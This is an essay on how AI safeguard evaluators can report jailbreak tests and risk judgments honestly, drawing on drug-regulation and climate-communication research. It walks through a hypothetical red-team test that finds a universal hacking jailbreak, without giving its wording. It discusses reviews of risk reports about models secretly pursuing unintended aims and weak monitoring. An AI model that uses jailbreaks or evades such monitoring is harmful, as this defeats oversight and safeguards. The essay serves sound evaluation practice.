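The FDA can approve a drug even if it helps only modestly and has serious side effects. Schwartz and Woloshin (2011), in *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, asked a national sample of US adults what they thought approval meant. According to Henry (2011), in *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*, 39% of the roughly 3,000 participants believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. A quarter believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

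The researchers also randomly divided the participants into three groups and asked them to choose between two cholesterol drugs and between two heartburn drugs. One cholesterol drug had reduced heart attacks, while the other had only lowered cholesterol. One heartburn drug was new, while the other had been approved eight years earlier. The control group got no explanation. The second group read that lower cholesterol doesn't always mean fewer heart attacks, and that a new drug's serious harms can take years to emerge. The third group read the same explanations plus advice on which kind of drug to ask for.

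| Choice | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |

A sentence or two of explanation changed the choices of about one person in eight for the cholesterol drugs and one in five for the heartburn drugs, and adding advice had no further effect. This is encouraging for evaluators, who may feel that it isn't their job to tell people what to do. But each explanation described a particular gap in the evidence, so the trial doesn't show that a general disclaimer such as "no test can guarantee safety" would help. Nearly half the people who read the explanations still chose the newer heartburn drug. The choices were also hypothetical, and a patient who has just seen an advertisement may be harder to persuade.

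Like lower cholesterol, a safeguard's good score against public jailbreaks is easy to measure but only loosely connected to the harm people care about. A caveat modelled on the trial would read: "We used only published jailbreaks. Attackers who adapt their methods often succeed where published ones fail." Cherla observes in *Communication of information about new cancer drugs* that even regulated information for patients and doctors rarely acknowledges what is still unknown when a drug is approved.

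Words like "probably" can also mislead readers. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers what probability each of 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report conveyed. The panel had defined "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%, but the volunteers' estimates were generally too close to 50%. The estimates also varied widely, partly according to what people already believed about climate change. Letting people consult the panel's table of definitions helped little, but their estimates improved when the number appeared beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

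A glossary at the back of an evaluation probably won't make its hedges clear to readers. CAISI's description of GLM-5.2 as "probably more robust" than other open-weight models would have been clearer with a number in the same sentence. Developers' reports have this problem too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other things, whether the company's models might secretly pursue aims that nobody intended. Its section headings describe one such danger as "very unlikely", "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", depending on which argument the section covers. Someone who reads only the headings has to guess how far apart these are. Evaluators who worry that a single number looks too exact can give a range, such as "probably (60 to 80%)".

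A seal contains no hedges. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Edelman checked more than 500,000 websites against a security company's data on which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known privacy certifier at the time, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference arose because TRUSTe did little to check its applicants and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. BBBOnLine, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, appeared to have a little value.

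Few visitors would have distinguished between a seal about privacy policies and a promise of freedom from spam, though TRUSTe could object that it had offered only the first. Similarly, few readers of "tested by AISI" would ask which harms the test covered.

Government safeguard tests are also voluntary, but Edelman's result doesn't directly apply to them. Nearly all of the largest American developers cooperate with evaluators, so taking part doesn't distinguish a careless company from a careful one. A developer is more likely to gain an advantage by choosing which model to submit, which harms to include and which results to publicise. Readers would learn nothing about these choices from a badge. If evaluators want to show that a company took part, they should list every model it offered for testing and every access request it refused.

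### Five sentences that evidence can support

An invented test can show how much detail each kind of claim needs. Suppose two experienced government red-teamers attack Model C from 2 to 13 November 2026. They send only text, through the public API, from ordinary accounts that the developer has exempted from bans. They have 60 hacking requests and call a jailbreak universal if it gets usable answers to at least 45. On the second day, after 31 combined working hours, they find a jailbreak that gets usable answers to 52. The developer repairs the safeguards and replaces build 1102 with build 1109, which the testers attack in the second week. They spend 10 hours trying the original jailbreak and 60 variants, all of which fail, and 70 hours searching for new universal jailbreaks without finding any.

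To report that a jailbreak exists, they could write:

> "On 3 November, a jailbreak got usable answers to 52 of our 60 hacking requests from Model C, build 1102, through the public API with all classifiers on. It worked in nine of ten repeat trials. It no longer works on build 1109."

This claim needs the date, the configuration, the harms in scope and the standard for success, but not the hours. Without the last sentence, readers would assume that customers are still using the vulnerable build. The testers haven't shown that any criminal knows the jailbreak, or that a novice could use the answers to carry out an attack, but the statement could easily lead to the headline "Model C helps criminals hack".

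To compare two systems, they need equal conditions. Suppose they also run an automated attacker on Model C and a rival, Model D:

> "We ran the same automated attacker on the public versions of both models, with 50 attempts per request. Model D gave usable answers to 27 of 60 hacking requests, and Model C, build 1109, gave usable answers to 6."

The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 50, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Dividing 27 by 6 does not justify announcing that Model C is "more than four times as safe", because that ratio applies only to this attacker and this number of attempts. With 5,000 attempts per request, the attacker might get nearly everything from both models. The comparison also does not cover biology, where Model D could be the stronger one.

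A claim about effort must describe the people who made it:

> "Two testers took a combined 31 hours, counted from the first prompt, to find a universal hacking jailbreak in build 1102. Each had previously broken at least five commercial models. They used public information and ordinary accounts that were exempt from bans."

A newspaper will probably shorten this to "Model C takes 31 hours to break". The 31 hours is a single timing, and under the simple model used earlier for search times, the testers' true average could be anywhere from about 8 hours to more than 1,200. The details about skill, knowledge and access are much the same as those certifiers use to score attack potential, so evaluators could report them in a form other fields already understand.

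A null result needs the most detail, because readers can't judge a failed search without knowing what the searchers tried:

> "In 70 hours of text-only attacks on build 1109, the same two testers found no universal hacking jailbreak. They did not try images or automated searches for universal jailbreaks."

By the rule of three, this 70-hour search rules out only systems that the pair would break in less than about 23 hours on average. Build 1102 took them 31 hours to break, so the search was too short to rule out that Model C is equally weak. "Model C withstood 70 hours of expert attack" makes the result sound like an achievement. If the testers found a narrower jailbreak during those 70 hours, they must report that too, or readers will take "no universal jailbreak" to mean "no jailbreak".

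No finding from such a test supports "Model C is secure". The testers can name one kind of attacker instead:

> "Before the test, we collected 400 public jailbreaks. None of them got build 1109 to give usable answers to more than three of our 60 hacking requests."

Readers can infer that someone who copied a jailbreak from a forum that month would probably have got little help from the model. "Secure against known attacks" would overstate this, since people in private groups may know jailbreaks that the testers never collected. Auditors have a cautious term for broader claims, "limited assurance", but using it requires agreed criteria for what counts as a strong safeguard.

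### Rewriting "the safeguards are strong"

A spokesperson with these results might announce that Model C's safeguards are strong. It would be hard to prove this false, because everyone can have their own standard for "strong", and readers wouldn't learn which attackers, harms or build the spokesperson had in mind. For a general audience, the evaluators could write:

> "In early November, two of our experts took 31 hours to find a way to make Model C help with most of the hacking requests we tried. The developer has since changed the safeguards, and this method no longer works. We searched the new version for 70 hours and found no other method that works as widely, but that search was too short to show that the new version is harder to break. We did not test images or any harm other than hacking."

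The remark about the short search rests on a calculation. Suppose the repair blocked the reported jailbreak but left others just as hard to find. If search times follow the exponential model, the chance that a new search lasts 70 hours without success, after a first search that took 31 hours, is 31/(31 + 70), or about 31%. Readers don't need the formula, but without the remark most would assume that the repair had made the system stronger.

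A developer might fairly object that the statement opens with a flaw customers no longer face, so the evaluators could describe the current build first. But they should keep the jailbreak in the same paragraph, because it is the best evidence of what experts can do to this kind of safeguard.

The build numbers, the testers' experience, the exemption from bans and the definition of "universal" can go in a short table under the statement. There is good evidence that ordinary people can use such tables. In trials published in 2009, researchers replaced the small print in drug advertisements with a one-page table of benefits and harms. When asked to choose between two heartburn drugs, 68% of the people who saw the table picked the more effective one, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual text.

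Evaluators should also check the overall impression a statement gives, because it can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. In November 2004, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis, after one year of a two-year trial. In its press release, the agency wrote that the manufacturer "has committed to continuing its trials". *FDA and the Media* points out that this was correct but did not convey how uncertain the evidence was. The law required the company to continue the trial, and the FDA had judged all earlier drugs for the disease on two years of results. The company suspended sales about three months after the approval, when patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection.

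An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by writing that a developer "has committed to further testing with us". Readers may take this as a sign of a responsible company, when the evaluator had asked for more testing because the first round was too short. A clearer statement would be "We have not tested enough to judge the repaired version, and the developer has agreed to give us two more weeks."

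### Keeping a best guess apart from the evidence for it

Evaluators often have an opinion that goes beyond what they can prove, and officials may want to hear it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has shown how to give such an opinion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

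The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

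Suppose that, before a test, evaluators think there is a 90% chance that a risk is low. If the test would detect a high risk only half the time, a clean result raises that chance to about 95%. If the test would detect it 95% of the time, a clean result raises the chance to more than 99%. The evaluators could write "we believe the risk is low" in both cases, but in the first case the test barely changed their belief.

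METR (2026) made a similar distinction in May, when it reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic report on models automating research. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own evaluations and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Safeguard testers must likewise decide how to count a model's empty replies, and they should state how they did so.

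For Model C, an opinion in METR's manner might read:

> "We think another expert team would probably (60 to 80%) find a universal hacking jailbreak in build 1109 within 200 hours. Our evidence is thin, because two people searched for one week. We tried no images, so we would have missed any jailbreak that needs them."

The chance of missing a jailbreak is the hardest of these to estimate. Evaluators could measure part of it by secretly giving some testers a build with a known weakness and counting how many find it. CAISI made a simpler check in its GLM-5.2 assessment, reproducing some of the developer's reported scores to rule out errors in its set-up. This confirmed that the model was running properly, but not that the jailbreak tests would catch a weakness.

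The layout of the GLM-5.2 assessment is also worth copying because it lets readers see at a glance who is making each claim. Each main chapter opens with a small table that has separate rows for CAISI's overall judgement, its results and the developer's claims. When Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding tests, CAISI printed the claim and commented that its own software test put the model significantly below Opus 4.6. On safeguards, CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results.

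Splitting a judgement into parts does make selective quotation easier. Anthropic could truthfully announce that METR agreed the risk was low and leave out the rest. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes this a little harder by putting the agreement and the main reservation in one sentence of its summary. In that sentence, METR agrees that the risks were low but thinks "it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". A careful journalist may notice if someone quotes the sentence only up to "but".

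### A grade or a description?

The statement "our evidence is thin" is little help to an official who has to decide within days whether to restrict a model. The official will apply some threshold anyway, and if it is unpublished, developers can't aim for it and nobody can check whether the government treats companies alike. The different treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 showed how unsatisfactory this is. A grade is also harder to spin than a page of careful prose, and busy readers are more likely to remember it.

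Saying only that a result is below a threshold can mislead readers when it is just below. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was only just below 2, and that METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording matched its best guess. But it had also written privately that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Anthropic could have written "about 2, and possibly more" in the public version, which is just as short and tells readers far more.

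Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues for descriptions on broader grounds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She writes that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She therefore thinks third parties should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult questions. She writes that a careful reader's interpretation of an earlier METR investigation she worked on is "about as good as mine".

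That works well for other researchers, but it asks a lot of a hospital manager choosing an AI product, who will probably look for a logo or a reassuring adjective instead. Jailbreak resistance is easier to grade than the risk Cotra discusses, because testers can count usable answers. But there is still no agreed pass mark, and no test result can settle how much risk the public should accept.

Officials could set and publish a threshold, and evaluators could report whether the evidence puts a system above it, puts it below, or is inconclusive. Suppose the threshold requires that experts need more than 100 hours on average to find a universal hacking jailbreak. For build 1102, the one timing of 31 hours is compatible with averages well below and well above 100. For build 1109, the failed search excludes only averages below 23 hours. In both cases, the test can't show whether the build meets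 the threshold. Officials would have to decide beforehand what follows from an inconclusive result, and whether the developer or the government should pay for more testing. This would be awkward, but a simple pass or fail would hide how weak the evidence is.

### What can evaluators safely publish?

Cotra gives three reasons for publishing evidence. Companies learn what their competitors are doing, which they can rarely discuss in private. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, can join the debate about standards. And outsiders can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

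Developers also have reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that the team can examine non-public information and publish its conclusions.

Evaluators should not publish the wording of a working jailbreak, or enough about its mechanism for others to rebuild it. Publication is unsafe even after the model is fixed, because a jailbreak for one model may work on the next, as one did with DeepSeek's. But an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the dates of a test, the number of requests, the hours spent or the definition of success. At most, the attacker learns that a determined search may succeed, which AISI's record has already made public. Published findings most often omit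 these details about the test.

Commercial secrecy can remove much more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, since faster competitors could add to the danger, but secrecy also suits Anthropic. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, and METR notes that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers depend on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

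Under its agreement, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says in one sentence at the start that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. A safeguard evaluator could adopt this almost word for word: "We have withheld the text of one jailbreak and a description of how it works. Nothing else that affects our conclusions is missing."

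A developer's right to stop publication is more worrying than a right to redact. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, none of which affected the conclusions. Still, if developers hold a veto, the public sees only the reviews they allowed, so even many favourable reviews are weak evidence. Government evaluators could avoid this by agreeing in advance to publish at least the dates, the scope and whether they found a universal jailbreak.

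### Who approves the quotation?

Developers often announce government findings themselves, so evaluators need some protection against misleading quotation. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a rule that lets it approve how a developer quotes it. Accountants have such protection when a US company includes their report in the documents for a public share offering, because the company must file their written consent. A similar consent requirement in a testing agreement would have let CAISI confirm or correct Anthropic's statement that its researchers "agree" Fable 5's safeguards are "extraordinarily strong".

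There are good arguments against giving evaluators this power. An agency that approves a quotation shares responsibility for the advertisement around it, and readers may take the approval as an endorsement of the product. That is hard to reconcile with NIST's rules against implied endorsement. An evaluator that relies on the developer for access to the next model may also struggle to refuse a flattering sentence. And approval doesn't bind journalists, who may reword the sentence, as one did with Anthropic's claim about CAISI.

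The evaluator's own words can also mislead readers, as the FDA's press release on Tysabri shows, but they give readers something to compare with the developer's version. The evaluator should probably publish a short statement on the same day as the developer's announcement. The developer could quote it in full or link to it, and would agree not to attribute any other opinion to the evaluator or its staff. The evaluator would keep the right to publicly correct a misleading summary. If security prevents the evaluator from publishing anything, the developer shouldn't be able to cite the result as a recommendation.

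### The White House's unpublished framework

In September 2026, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models. June's executive order provides for classified tests of models' hacking ability. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", which developers in the voluntary programme are asked to give the government up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it. The order does not publicly define the term.

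Some of the secrecy is sensible. If the government published the test tasks, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or not, and hostile states would learn which hacking abilities worry the government most. It is harder to see why the public shouldn't know what kinds of ability count, roughly how high the threshold is, or how a developer can challenge a mistake.

The NSA's director both sets and applies the standard, so the federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors who could catch errors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that this would take extra time and resources. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to the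 models, because the order contains none.

Independent assessors would make the decisions more reliable without revealing the tests, but the public could still easily misread the label. Readers could take "covered" to mean protected and "frontier" as praise, so a developer might even advertise the designation. When the government names such a model, it could add two sentences without revealing anything classified: "This model met our threshold for hacking ability on 3 August. We did not test whether its safeguards prevent misuse."
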